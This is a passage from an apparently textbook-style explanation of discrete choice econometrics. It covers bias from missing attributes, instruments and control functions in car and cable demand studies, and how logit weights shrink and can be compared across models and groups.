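Mixed logit lets tastes differ between people, but it does not correct for a missing attribute that is correlated with a recorded one. The weight on the recorded attribute then includes part of the effect of the missing one, as in section 1, where the slower bus service was also more crowded.

Suppose that people choose between cars, and that the utility of each car is

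U = −1 × price + 1 × quality + ε

The analyst records the price but not the quality. On average, quality rises by 0.8 for each extra unit of price, so when price rises by one unit, utility changes by −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The estimated weight on price is therefore about −0.2, and buyers seem hardly to care what they pay. (The estimate is not exactly −0.2 because the part of quality that does not vary with price joins ε and changes the scale.) If quality instead rises by 1.2 per unit of price, the estimated weight is about +0.2, and buyers seem to prefer paying more. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

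When an attribute is missing from the data, analysts can't always tell in which direction it biases their estimates. *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models* (Petrin and Train, 2009) gives the example of unrecorded advertising. A firm may raise its price while it advertises, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Or it may advertise a sale, which makes them look more sensitive.

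### What must be independent of what

In a random-utility model, controlling for all relevant attributes means that the unobserved component ε is independent of the recorded attributes. Its distribution must then be the same whether the price is high or low.

This requires less than recording every cause of choice. If someone buys a Honda because her sister drives one, the analyst can leave that out, because it is unrelated to the price. But it requires more than ε averaging zero at every price. Suppose option A's average utility exceeds option B's by 1 whatever the price, but the scale of ε is 1 when A is cheap and 2 when A is expensive. A's share is then 73 per cent when it is cheap and 62 per cent when it is expensive. An analyst who assumes a constant scale will wrongly conclude that the high price has halved the difference in average utility.

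For average effects, there are two ways to get the right answer. Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, study what happens when an analyst replaces full information about a product with a summary of it. Their formula covers averages such as the average partial effect, which is the average change in the probability of a choice when an attribute changes by one unit:

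θ* − θ = E[(g* − g)(α* − α)]

θ* is the effect the analyst would find with full information, and θ is the effect she finds with the summary. g* and g are the corresponding predictions of demand. The α's are weights that make products with different prices comparable, and they depend on how likely each price was, given what the analyst knows. The bias is the average product of the error in g and the error in α, so it disappears if either error is zero. The analyst can therefore avoid bias by recording either everything that affects demand or everything that determines the price. If a shop hands out discounts by lottery, with better odds for coats than for shirts, she needs to know only which items are coats, even if buyers care a lot about colour and cut.

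### Comparing a product with itself

The simplest remedy is to give every product its own constant, which economists call a fixed effect. The constant absorbs every attribute of the product that stays the same, recorded or not, so the weight on price comes only from changes in the same product's price. If a car's price rises from 20 to 22 and its quality does not change, its utility falls by 2, which gives the true weight of −1. This adds the assumption that unobserved quality stays the same while the price changes. If the maker also fits better seats worth 1.6 in utility, utility falls by only 0.4 and the estimate is −0.2 again.

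Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use this approach for clothes and shoes sold on Amazon. They compared 186,335 weekly price changes for 7,725 products with the changes in those products' sales ranks. They also controlled for the products' text, photographs and listed attributes, in seven different combinations, in case demand for different kinds of clothes was moving in different directions. A price increase of 1 per cent lowered their index of demand by 1.14 to 1.17 per cent, whichever combination they used. They convert this into a fall of about 1.9 per cent in the quantity sold, using an estimate of how sales rank relates to sales.

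The close agreement suggests that, once each product is compared with itself, text and photographs contain little that affects both price changes and demand. In a presentation, Spindler (2026), a co-author of the paper, similarly reports that numerical summaries of the products strongly predict how sensitive buyers are to price, but that leaving them out hardly biases the average effect once the analyst accounts for past prices and visibility. Neither result rules out bias from something missing from the product descriptions, such as a week of promotion that coincides with a price cut.

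Fixed effects also require a lot of data. In the car market of the 1970s and 1980s, more than 100 models were on sale in a typical year, but the largest public survey with detailed information on car purchases recorded only about 500 new purchases a year. If everyone in a market pays the same price, a car's constant combines the effects of its price and its quality, so the analyst needs a further assumption to separate them.

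### Instruments and the American car market

An instrument is something that changes a product's price but is unrelated to its unobserved quality. Suppose each car's price equals its shipping cost plus its quality, and shipping costs are unrelated to quality. (If quality has twice the standard deviation of shipping costs, this produces the slope of 0.8.) Cars that cost one unit more to ship are, on average, one unit more expensive and equally good. Their average utility is lower by 1, which gives the true weight on price.

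The usual instrumental-variable methods need an equation in which unobserved quality is simply added on, and choice probabilities do not have that form. In 1994 the economist Steven Berry solved this by working backwards from market shares to utilities. Write ξ for the unobserved quality of a product, averaged over buyers, and s₀ for the share of households that buy no new car. In the logit model,

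ln(sⱼ / s₀) = βxⱼ + ξⱼ

where x includes the price. This is the calculation of section 1 with one more term. If two cars have the same price and recorded attributes but one outsells the other two to one, its unobserved quality is higher by ln 2, or 0.69. Analysts who left out ξ had to attribute every gap between predicted and actual shares to sampling error, which is tiny in national sales figures, so statistical tests almost always rejected their models.

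Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, applied the method to nearly all the cars sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990. They counted each model in each year as one observation, for a total of 2,217. They recorded price, size, power relative to weight, miles per dollar of petrol, and whether air conditioning was standard. They did not record style, prestige or reputation, which ξ represents.

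Their instruments were the recorded attributes of other cars. A manufacturer can't charge much more than the cost of production for a car with many close substitutes, so the attributes of rival cars affect its price. They do not affect what a buyer gets from the car itself. The table compares logit models without and with the instruments. The elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 per cent. In a logit model, it is almost exactly the weight times the price when the product's market share is very small.

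| | Without instruments | With instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on price, per $1,000 | −0.089 | −0.216 |
| Elasticity for a car at the median price, $8,728 | −0.78 | −1.89 |
| Price below which demand is inelastic | about $11,200 | about $4,600 |
| Observations with inelastic demand, out of 2,217 | 1,494 | 22 |
| Weight on power relative to weight | −0.12 | 1.97 |
| Weight on air conditioning | −0.04 | 1.29 |

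Demand is inelastic when a price increase of 1 per cent lowers sales by less than 1 per cent. A maker facing inelastic demand could raise its price, take in more money and build fewer cars, so it is hard to believe that demand was inelastic for two thirds of the cars. With instruments, almost all the inelastic demands disappear. The weights on power and air conditioning change too, because expensive cars tend to have both. When the model understates how much buyers dislike a high price, it fits their choices by also understating how much they like the features that come with it.

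Even with instruments, the logit model assumes that everyone has the same tastes. It still implies that every car sells for about $4,600 to $4,800 more than it costs to make, which is more than the price of the cheapest car in the data, a $3,393 Yugo. Berry and colleagues' full model therefore also lets tastes vary, as in mixed logit. No formula then turns shares into utilities, so a computer starts with a guess for each car's average utility and predicts the shares. If it predicts 1 per cent for a car that had 2 per cent, it raises that car's utility by ln(2/1). It repeats this adjustment for all the cars until the predicted shares match the observed ones.

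In the full model, demand is elastic for all 2,217 observations. Among the cars listed for 1990, the elasticity ranged from about −6.5 for a Mazda 323 to −3.0 for a Lexus LS400, and the estimated margin ranged from $801 for the Mazda to $10,975 for a BMW 735i. A $1,000 increase in the price of the Mazda would raise sales of the similar Nissan Sentra by 0.7 per cent and sales of the Lexus by 0.001 per cent.

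These figures are more plausible than the uncorrected ones, but that does not show that the instruments are valid. The method requires ξ to be unrelated, on average, to the recorded attributes of every car. A manufacturer that fits a powerful engine probably also pays attention to the styling, which would violate this assumption. Berry and colleagues call it strong and defend it as a natural place to start. In their simple logit model, the recorded attributes and price explain only 39 per cent of the variation in the cars' average utility and ξ accounts for the rest, so any failure of the assumption could matter a great deal. More recently, researchers have looked for sources of price variation that are more plausibly unrelated to quality. *Estimating Demand with Recentered Instruments* (2025), for example, constructs its instruments from exogenous shocks to supply.

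The model also assumes that unobserved quality adds the same amount to utility whatever the price, but prestige might make buyers less sensitive to price. Gandhi, Kim and Petrin tested this assumption on the original car data in *Identification and Estimation in Discrete Choice Demand Models* and rejected it. When they let unobserved quality interact with price, they estimated significantly more elastic demand. The correction from −0.089 to −0.216 was probably in the right direction, but the size of the true effect depends on how quality enters utility.

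### Using the price as a clue

A control function uses instruments to estimate the missing quality and then includes the estimate in the choice model. In the example with shipping costs, the analyst predicts each car's price from its shipping cost. The residual, which is the actual price minus the predicted price, equals the car's quality apart from a constant. She adds this residual to the utility function as if it were a recorded attribute. Two cars with the same residual differ in price only because of shipping, so the weight on price is again −1.

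Petrin and Train tried this on the choices of 11,810 American households between an antenna, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. Cable prices and programming quality both varied across 172 local markets, but nobody had recorded the quality. As the instrument for the price in each market, they used the average price the same cable company charged in other markets. This is valid if prices move together because of the company's costs, but not if they move together because of a national advertising campaign.

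Without a correction, the weight on price was −0.02 for the poorest of five income groups and positive for the three richest, which included most households. With the control function, it was −0.10 for the poorest group and clearly negative for all five. The weight on extra cable channels changed from negative to positive. The residual had a positive weight, as one would expect if unusually expensive services were better in ways the data did not record.

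Petrin and Train also applied Berry's method to the same data and got −0.09. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on which of the two techniques is used. It does little to test the instruments, because both techniques relied on prices in other markets. When Petrin and Train replaced those prices with the average characteristics of local residents, the control function gave a still larger price effect. They point out that this would happen if prices in other markets partly reflected shared changes in demand.

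The control function is easier to compute than Berry's method, and it works when some products have few or no recorded sales, where Berry's method fails because it needs accurate market shares. But it requires the residual from the price equation to capture everything that connects the price to unobserved quality. That is reasonable if firms charge their costs plus a fixed margin. In most markets with a few competing firms, however, each price depends on the unobserved quality of all the products, as Berry and Haile (2009) note in *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers*. A rise in a rival's quality can then lower a car's price, and so its residual, although the car has not changed. Berry and Haile's *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (2022) concludes that control functions are valid only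 under strong restrictions on functional form, which even the standard demand models violate.

### Measuring what was missing

Sometimes the analyst can measure the missing attribute. A transport survey can ask people how comfortable they find each service, or how much they worry about pollution. A latent-variable model treats the answers as imperfect measures of an unobserved attitude or perception, and includes that variable in the utility function. *Addressing Endogeneity in Discrete Choice Models* (2010) compares this method with control functions.

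If the answers are noisy, adding them to the model as one more attribute removes only part of the bias. Suppose that the analyst of the car market has a quality rating for each car, and that half of the variation in the ratings is noise. If all the variables are normally distributed, including the rating moves the weight on price only from −0.2 to about −0.33. Even if only 6 per cent of the variation were noise, the weight would be about −0.81 rather than −1. The price still carries information about quality that the rating lacks, so the model attributes part of the effect of quality to price.

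Latent-variable models deal with this by using several questions to separate the attitude from the noise in the answers. They assume that the noise is unrelated to the choice. But taking the bus every day may lead a commuter to tell the interviewer that it is comfortable. Her answer is then partly a result of her choice, and controlling for it may introduce a new bias.

Product descriptions and photographs are another source of measurements that does not depend on what buyers say about themselves. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) uses pre-trained deep learning models to turn them into lists of numbers, which can capture visual design and other features that are hard to record, so the analyst no longer has to decide which attributes to collect. The paper uses these measurements to identify which products buyers regard as substitutes. These measurements would remove the bias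 in the weight on price only if they captured the attributes that affect both price and demand, and some of those, such as a car's reliability, are not visible in a photograph.

### What Berry and Haile prove

The studies of cars and cable television assumed particular formulas for utility and particular distributions of tastes. Steven Berry and Philip Haile asked whether unlimited data would determine demand without these assumptions. Here "demand" means the function that gives the share of people who choose each option at any prices, attributes and levels of unobserved quality. It therefore gives the effect of changing only one price.

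They prove that it would, given the right variation in the data. *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data* (2014) covers the case where the analyst has only market shares and prices. The analyst then typically needs instruments for every price and every quantity. Quantities need them because inferring one product's unobserved quality from shares involves the shares of all the products, which themselves depend on quality. The attributes of rival products can serve as instruments for the quantities.

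With data on individual choices, the analyst needs instruments only for prices. Suppose she has data on commuters in many towns, each with one train line, and knows how far each commuter lives from the station. Everyone in a town faces the same fare and the same unobserved quality of service, so neither can explain why near and distant residents choose differently. In each town, she finds the distance at which 30 per cent of people take the train. If it is 1 kilometre in one town and 3 in another, the train in the second town has an advantage that offsets 2 kilometres of extra distance. That advantage combines any difference in fares with any difference in unobserved quality. She compares all the towns this way, then uses an instrument for fares, such as the local cost of electricity, to separate the two.

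The general proof follows this pattern and rests on several conditions.

- There must be at least as many personal characteristics as products, not counting the option of choosing none of them. They must shift the relative appeal of the products, but no characteristic has to affect only one.
- Characteristics and unobserved quality must combine in a restricted way, as distance and quality did when one offset the other.
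- Different values of the characteristics must lead to different choice probabilities.
- Some set of choice probabilities must occur in every market among people with suitable characteristics. In the example this was 30 per cent. It can be any figure, and the data show whether one exists.
- The instruments must move prices in a rich enough way. If electricity has only two possible costs, the analyst can fit a straight line through the two average fares, but she can't tell whether the true relationship is curved.

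Data from one town are not enough, however many commuters they include, because all the commuters face the same fare. Berry and Haile warn that studies of a single market may therefore depend on their assumed formulas more than their authors realise. The analyst can still learn the effect of price when other recorded attributes are related to unobserved quality, for example when bigger cars are also better made, if the instruments for price remain valid among products that share those attributes.

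These results identify demand, but not the utilities behind it. Their 2009 paper also recovers the joint distribution of people's utilities, but this requires personal characteristics that vary enough to make people almost certain to choose any given option. If only 60 per cent of commuters take the train even among those who live next to the station, the data cannot show how strongly the other 40 per cent dislike it. The 2022 paper does not assume that people maximise utility, so their choices may reflect mistakes or options they overlooked. It notes that whether people maximise utility matters for recovering utilities and for predicting the effect of giving people information.

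### Why randomised prices are not enough

Surveys with made-up options routinely set prices by lottery. This makes price independent of everything else the experimenter controls, but not of what respondents imagine about attributes the survey leaves out. If respondents see only the price of each car and believe that quality rises by 0.8 per unit of price, they will choose as if the weight on price were −0.2.

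Whether −0.2 is then wrong depends on the question. It correctly predicts how these people choose when they see only a price, but it would mislead a government that wants to tax cars, because buyers know that a tax does not improve the car.

The experimenter can measure these inferences by asking respondents how good they expect each car to be, or by telling a randomly chosen half of them its quality. If the weight on price is −0.2 among respondents who aren't told and −1 among those who are, and the scale is the same in both groups, inferred quality accounts for the difference. But describing an attribute only removes inferences about that attribute. A respondent who knows about the seats and the engine may still take a low price as a sign that the car will break down. The experimenter can also give respondents another reason for the price differences, such as a random discount, but this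 works only if they believe it.

Some surveys are not fully randomised. To keep the questions realistic, the designer may start from a choice the respondent made in real life and then make the option she chose worse or the others better. A person who took the train although it was slow probably had some unrecorded reason to like it, and she still has that reason when she answers the survey. The attributes she sees therefore depend on her ε. Guevara and Hess (2019) develop a correction for such data in *A control-function approach to correct for endogeneity in discrete choice models*.

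### Options that people never considered

Section 2 showed that a commuter who sometimes overlooks the bus can make the bus look worse than it is. The same happens when a shop is out of stock, a doctor mentions only two hospitals or a buyer has never heard of a brand. In each case, the analyst can't tell whether the person disliked an option or never considered it.

Suppose that half of a town's commuters don't know about the bus. Of the others, 60 per cent take it and 40 per cent drive, so 30 per cent of all commuters take the bus. If an analyst fits a logit model as though everyone chose between the two, the bus's estimated utility is 0.85 lower than the car's, although it is 0.41 higher among commuters who know about the bus. Awareness acts like an unobserved attribute, and it may well be correlated with recorded ones. If the bus company advertises only its cheapest routes, awareness falls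 as the fare rises, and the analyst will overstate how much commuters dislike higher fares.

Even an ideal experiment with fares may not reveal whether commuters overlook some options. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, compares a model in which people consider every option with one in which they may overlook some, for reasons unrelated to prices and other recorded attributes. He proves that if those attributes vary only within limits, the two models are observationally equivalent. A commuter who doesn't know about the bus behaves like one whose ε for it is so low that she wouldn't take it at any fare in the data.

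For some purposes this does no harm, since both models give the same range of predictions for a change in fares and the same average gain to commuters when fares fall. But their predictions differ for an advertising campaign that tells everyone about the bus. The campaign changes nothing if people already considered the bus, but if they did not, the average gain could be anything from zero upwards without limit, because the data don't show how much the people who had never heard of the bus would like it.

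Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that people considered some minimum number of options, without specifying which ones. If a household considered at least three of five insurance policies, the one it bought must be among its three favourites, because it overlooked at most two. This usually leaves a range of possible preferences. They applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim the household pays itself. A household that pays a high premium for a low deductible looks extremely cautious if it considered every option, but ordinary caution explains the same choice if the agent never quoted a high deductible or the household ruled one out because it had no savings.

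Earlier studies had often found implausibly high risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues could explain the choices with low risk aversion, and at least a quarter of households were effectively risk neutral. For more than three quarters of households, the researchers had to assume a limited choice set to explain what the household bought. They also assumed that households maximise expected utility over the options they consider, so this share may include some households that saw every policy and made a mistake.

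Repeated choices can help recover people's choice sets. Someone who keeps switching between two brands of cereal and never buys a third probably considers only those two. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, prove that as few as three choices per person can be enough to identify both the distribution of choice sets and how people choose from each. The sets must stay the same over time and lead to sufficiently different patterns of choice. If there are many possible sets, many choices per person are also needed. In American data on cereal purchases, they found that ignoring differences in choice sets biased the estimated price elasticities.

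Their main theorem also assumes that, among people with the same choice set and recorded characteristics, one week's choice is independent of the next. Stable differences in taste would violate this assumption. In the town of loyalists, 60 per cent of residents drive every day because they prefer it. An analyst who attributed all lasting differences in people's choices to their choice sets and recorded characteristics would conclude that these residents had only ever considered the car.

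## Why do estimates change when an unrelated attribute is left out?

If someone buys a Honda because her sister drives one, leaving the sister's car out of a logit model moves the estimated weight on price closer to zero. This shift is different from the bias described in the last section, because which car her sister drives is unrelated to the Honda's price.

In linear regression, which predicts a measured quantity such as a wage, leaving out an unrelated variable does not change the other estimated weights. In *Log Odds and Ends*, Norton (2012) constructed 10,000 observations of an outcome that depended on five variables unrelated to one another. The estimated weights on three of them were exactly 0.5, 1 and 2 whether or not the regression included the other two, though leaving those two out made the estimates less precise. Norton then recorded only whether each outcome was above zero and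 fitted a probit model to the yes-or-no answers. Leaving out the same two variables now reduced the first weight from 0.50 to 0.11, and the second and third weights fell in roughly the same proportion.

Logit and probit weights are measured in units of the spread of the unobserved component, as section 2 showed. Leaving out a cause of choice makes it part of the unobserved component and so makes that unit larger, which turns the same effect on utility into a smaller number. This doesn't happen with wages, which are measured in dollars regardless of what the analyst knows about the worker.

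### How much the weights shrink

For a choice between two options, let x₁ and x₂ be the differences between the options in two attributes, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are unrelated. The first option's lead in utility is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

where ε is the difference between the two unobserved components. In the logit model each component has a standard deviation of 1.28 and so a variance of 1.645, which gives their difference a variance of 3.29.

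If the analyst does not record x₂, then β₂x₂ joins ε, and the variance of everything she has not recorded rises to 3.29 + β₂²var(x₂). The logit formula still fixes that variance at 3.29. Fitting the model therefore amounts to dividing the whole equation by the factor by which the standard deviation has grown, and the estimated weight on x₁ is approximately

b₁ ≈ β₁ × √3.29 / √(3.29 + β₂²var(x₂))

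Any other weights in the model shrink by the same factor. They shrink more when people care more about the omitted attribute or when that attribute varies more. Neither a larger sample nor setting x₁ at random in an experiment prevents this, because randomisation only ensures that x₁ and x₂ are unrelated. Norton notes that the weights also shrink in models with more than two options.

Mood's *Logistic Regression*, which made many sociologists aware of the problem, tested the formula on 1,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 cases each. Both variables were normally distributed with variance 1, and the true weight on x₁ was 1.

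| True weight on x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate for x₁ when x₂ is left out | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Estimate predicted by the formula | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

(Mood prints the first prediction as 0.97, but the formula gives 0.964.) When the model included x₂, the average estimate was 1.00 in all three cases.

The simulated estimates are lower than the predictions because the formula accounts for the variance of the unobserved component but not for the shape of its distribution. When x₂ has a weight of 2, it contributes 4 of the 7.29 units of variance, and the sum of the normal x₂ term and the logistic ε is close to normal. A probit model, which assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, would give x₁ a weight of 1/√7.29, or 0.37. Norton puts logit weights at roughly 1.6 times probit weights for the same data, which would make the logit weight 0.59.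 The formula instead multiplies 0.37 by 1.81, the ratio of the logistic standard deviation to the normal one, which gives 0.67. The simulated estimate of 0.61 is much closer to 0.59. For a probit model with a normally distributed omitted variable, the corresponding formula is exact, because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal.

### Why averaging flattens the curve

Mood also constructed an example in which a student's chance of going to university depends on IQ and sex. Girls are much more likely to go, but boys and girls have the same distribution of IQ. The estimated weight on IQ is 0.80 per standard deviation when IQ is alone in the model and 0.99 when sex is added, although IQ and sex are uncorrelated.

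The true weights in Mood's example are 1 for IQ and 2 for being a girl. The probabilities they imply show where the 0.80 comes from:

| | Average IQ | IQ one standard deviation higher | Rise in probability | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 points | 1.00 |
| Girls | 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 1.00 |
| All students | 50.0% | 69.0% | 19.0 points | 0.80 |

The probability for all students is the average of the probabilities for boys and girls, but the log odds do not average in the same way. Boys reach the steep middle part of their curve at a higher IQ than girls do. The combined curve therefore rises more gradually than either group's curve, and a logit model fitted to it gives IQ a smaller weight.

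### Comparing models with different controls

Researchers often fit a model with one variable of interest and then add others to see how much of its effect they explain. In linear regression, the fall in the variable's weight measures this. In a logit model, the added variables can change the weight in two ways. If they are correlated with the variable of interest, they may account for part of its effect, which lowers its weight. They also shrink the unobserved component, which raises every weight.

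Williams and Jorgensen (2022), in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*, demonstrate the problem with 1,372 voters in the American presidential election of 2008. In a logit model of voting for Obama rather than McCain, the weight on being white shrank by only 8 per cent, from −2.32 to −2.13, when they added age, income, and feelings about George W. Bush and about feminists. In a linear regression that codes a vote for Obama as 1 and a vote for McCain as 0, the same additions reduced the racial difference by 39 per cent, from 44 percentage points to 27. Someone who saw only the logit weights would conclude that the added variables explain very little of the racial difference in voting.

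Sometimes the two changes cancel out. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2010), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, simulated 2,000 choices in which a control variable accounted for half of another variable's effect. The estimated weight on the other variable was 0.252 without the control and 0.254 with it.

A change in the unit can also be mistaken for a change in a variable's effect. Williams and Jorgensen constructed 500 cases with two unrelated yes-or-no variables. The weight on the first was 2.17 when the second was left out of the model and 4.50 when it was included. In a linear regression, such an increase would suggest that leaving out the second variable had hidden part of the first one's effect. Nothing was hidden in this case, and the linear estimate was 0.48 both times.

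Mood points out that adding a variable can't reduce a weight by changing the unit. If the weight falls, the added variable must therefore account for part of the effect, though the fall may understate that part. If the weight stays the same or rises, the analyst can't tell from the two weights whether the added variable explains any of the effect.

Williams and Jorgensen easily found dozens of recent articles that compare logit models in this way, but they guess that the distortions are not severe in most of them. When they reanalysed the data from one, a study of the attitudes of black and white students, the errors were modest. They call their own constructed example extreme because its effects are unusually strong. The predicted probability of the outcome is below 2 per cent when both variables are "no" and above 99 per cent when both are "yes".

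### Putting two models on the same scale

The change of unit does not affect ratios of weights, because the unit cancels, as it did for the value of time in section 2. A ratio changes only if the omitted attribute is correlated with a recorded one or badly distorts the shape of the unobserved component. The shrinkage therefore matters little to an economist estimating willingness to pay, but a sociologist measuring how much of one variable's effect a control explains needs another method.

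In 1984 the sociologists Christopher Winship and Robert Mare proposed y-standardisation, which changes the unit from the spread of the unobserved component to the spread of the whole lead in utility, recorded and unrecorded parts together. How much people's leads differ does not depend on what the analyst has recorded, so this spread can serve as a common unit for models fitted to the same people. The analyst estimates it as

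√(var(V) + 3.29)

where V is the systematic utility that the model predicts, and divides each weight by it. In Mood's university example the spread is 1.98 without sex in the model and 2.30 with it. The standardised weights on IQ are 0.40 and 0.43, so an apparent increase of 24 per cent shrinks to 7.

In the voting data, y-standardisation gives a fall of 39 per cent, just as linear regression does. But for the two unrelated variables whose weights doubled, it still shows an increase of 19.5 per cent when the true change is zero. Karlson and colleagues constructed a case where it does worse, using a highly skewed control variable that is unrelated to the variable of interest. When they add the control, the raw weight rises from 0.360 to 0.466, while the standardised weight falls from 0.195 to 0.166. A researcher would wrongly conclude from the raw weights that the control had been hiding part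 of the effect, and from the standardised weights that it explained part of the effect. Karlson and colleagues attribute the failure to the skewed predictions, whose variance is a poor measure of how spread out they are.

Their own method avoids the problem by keeping the unit the same in both models. It first uses linear regression to predict the control z from the variable of interest x, and keeps the residual z̃, which is the part of z that x does not predict. It then fits one logit model with x and z̃ and another with x and z. If z = θx + z̃, then

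β₁x + β₂z = (β₁ + β₂θ)x + β₂z̃

so the two models make identical predictions and have the same unobserved component. In the model with z̃, the weight on x includes the part of its effect that it shares with the control. In the model with z, it does not. The difference between the two weights is the part that the control accounts for.

In the simulation where the ordinary comparison found no change, this method gives a weight of 0.475 without the control and 0.254 with it. The control accounts for 46.5 per cent of the effect, close to the true half. For 2008 voters, the weight on being white is −3.51 without the control and −2.13 with it, which is 39 per cent smaller in size. For the two unrelated variables, both weights are 4.50, as they should be.

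The method measures proportions better than sizes, because its unit is still that of the model with all the controls. Karlson and colleagues applied it to 8,167 American students to see why those from richer families were more likely to finish high school. The weight on family income, including whatever income shares with the controls, was 1.01 when academic ability was the only control and 2.19 when each parent's education was added, although the effect was the same. The share of the effect that the controls account for does not depend on the unit. It was 25 per cent for ability alone and 82 per cent for all three controls together. Comparing ordinary logit weights would have given 19 and 59 per cent.

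### Average partial effects

Analysts can also stop measuring effects on utility and measure them on the probability of a choice. In a logit model, a small increase in x₁ changes a person's choice probability p at a rate of β₁ × p(1 − p). The average partial effect is the average of this rate over everyone in the data. Mood calculated it for 20,000 simulated cases in which x₁ had a true weight of 1 and the unrelated x₂ a true weight of 2:

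| | x₂ left out | x₂ included |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated weight on x₁ | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| Average of p(1 − p) | 0.228 | 0.141 |
| Average partial effect of x₁ | 0.143 | 0.142 |

The weight rises by 60 per cent when x₂ is included, but the average partial effect hardly changes. The predicted probabilities are then closer to 0 or 1, where p(1 − p) is smaller, and this offsets the larger weight. The middle row follows from the other two.

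A later article, *Logistic regression* (Mood 2017), explains why the two changes nearly cancel. Whether or not a model includes x₂, it has to come close to the share of people in the data who choose an option at each value of x₁, so the average slope of the predicted probabilities must be about the same. In the university example, a one-step rise in IQ adds 19 points for students as a whole, the average of 23 points for boys and 15 for girls.

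The later article also shows that a logit weight is approximately the average partial effect divided by the variance in people's choices that the model leaves unexplained. When half of the people choose an option, the total variance is 0.25. In the simulated data, the model without x₂ explains about 9 per cent of that variance and the model with x₂ about 43 per cent. The second model leaves less variance unexplained, so its weight on x₁ is larger even though nothing about x₁ has changed.

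In simulations, Cramer (2007, *Robustness of Logit Analysis*) found that leaving out an unrelated variable does not bias the estimated effects on the outcome, even when it severely distorts the distribution of the unobserved component. Norton found the same in simulations, except when the omitted variable was highly skewed.

Many researchers instead report the effect for a person with average attributes, which can change when x₂ is added. In the same 20,000 cases, Mood finds that this effect rises from 0.157 to 0.251. In a second data set, where only 14 per cent of people choose the option, it falls from 0.076 to 0.044. Whether it rises or falls depends on how close the average person's probability is to 50 per cent.

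Mood argues that an analyst who wants only the average effect does not need a logit model. A linear regression on the same binary data also gives 0.143, and in another 1,000 simulations the two methods gave nearly identical answers. The drawback is that readers may take a single number to mean that the effect is the same for everyone, when it may be large for people who are undecided and close to zero for everyone else.

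Karlson and colleagues reject the claim that average partial effects are safe for comparing models. In their data on high schools, the average partial effect of family income was 0.104 in a model with no controls and 0.170 in a model with the residuals of all three controls, which are uncorrelated with income. They attribute the gap to the change of scale, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If the residuals were fully independent of income, averaging over them would reproduce the graduation rate at each level of income, and the two effects should nearly agree unless the logit curve fitted badly. But linear regression only makes the residuals uncorrelated with income, so they may still, for example, vary more among poor families than among rich ones. The gap is still a good reason to use the residual method to measure how much a control explains.

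An average partial effect does not measure utility, because the same gain in the utility of the bus changes far fewer choices in a town of committed drivers than in one where most people are undecided.

### Is the smaller weight wrong?

Mood describes an estimate such as 0.61 as biased towards zero. Buis (2015) disagrees in *Logistic regression*, a reply to Mood. He argues that a probability is an assessment of how likely something is given certain information. An analyst who knows a student's IQ and sex is therefore estimating a different probability from an analyst who knows only the IQ. More information makes the analyst surer and moves the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so Buis thinks a measure of effect should grow when the analyst adds relevant variables to the model. In his view, a logit weight correctly describes how the odds change with x₁ given the other variables in the model, and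 the average partial effect is questionable because it stays the same when those variables are added.

Buis and Mood disagree about whether a single weight, taken on its own, needs correcting, but they agree that comparing weights between models with different controls does not work. Buis suggests using the method of Karlson and colleagues for such comparisons.

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, give an example with no hidden variable. A treatment raises the number of successes among 300 men from 150 to 200, and among 300 women from 60 to 100, which doubles the odds of success in each group. Among all 600 people, successes rise from 210 to 300, and the odds increase by a factor of only 1.86. Both factors are calculated from complete counts and describe the effect in different groups of people, so neither can be a biased estimate of the other.

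According to Kuha and Mills, the unknown scale matters only to a researcher studying effects on a hidden continuous variable behind the yes-or-no outcome. They examined 100 articles that cited Mood, of which 84 analysed yes-or-no outcomes such as death, marriage or unemployment. None clearly distinguished the outcome from a hidden variable behind it, and such a variable was arguably of interest in only 17 per cent. For researchers who do want to study the hidden variable, they recommend measuring it better, with several indicators instead of one.

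They mention discrete choice in economics as one of the exceptions, because there the hidden variable is the difference between two options' utilities. Someone who fits a logit model to infer utilities therefore can't adopt Buis's reply and ignore the scale. But in Mood's simulation, 1 and 0.61 measure the same effect on utility in different units, just as 1 yard and 0.91 metres are the same length. The units differ because an analyst who records x₂ and one who does not have different unobserved components, so 0.61 is not a bad estimate of a real effect of 1. Mood's later article moves some way towards this position, arguing that the logit model and its weights are not wrong in themselves, and that the trouble comes from using them to answer questions they don't fit.

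In the university example, the right weight on IQ depends on what the analyst knows and wants to find out. An admissions office that knows applicants' IQ but not their sex should forecast enrolment with 0.80, because that weight describes students whose sex is unknown. A teacher who wants to compare the chances of two girls with different IQs should use 0.99, together with the weight on sex, because 0.80 would understate the difference in their log odds. A researcher who wants to know whether sex explains part of the effect of IQ should not compare the two weights. Average partial effects and the method of Karlson and colleagues both correctly show that sex explains none of it.

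## Can recovered utilities be compared across samples, groups and countries?

The methods of the last section compare models fitted to the same people. Different groups may also have different tastes, which makes comparing their weights harder. Suppose commuters in two countries give a comfortable seat the same weight, 1, but the scale of the unobserved component is 1 in one country and 1.43 in the other. The logit estimates are then 1.0 and 0.7. The estimates would also be 1.0 and 0.7 if both scales were 1 and commuters in the second country cared 30 per cent less about seats. We cannot tell from the two samples which explanation is right, however large the samples are.

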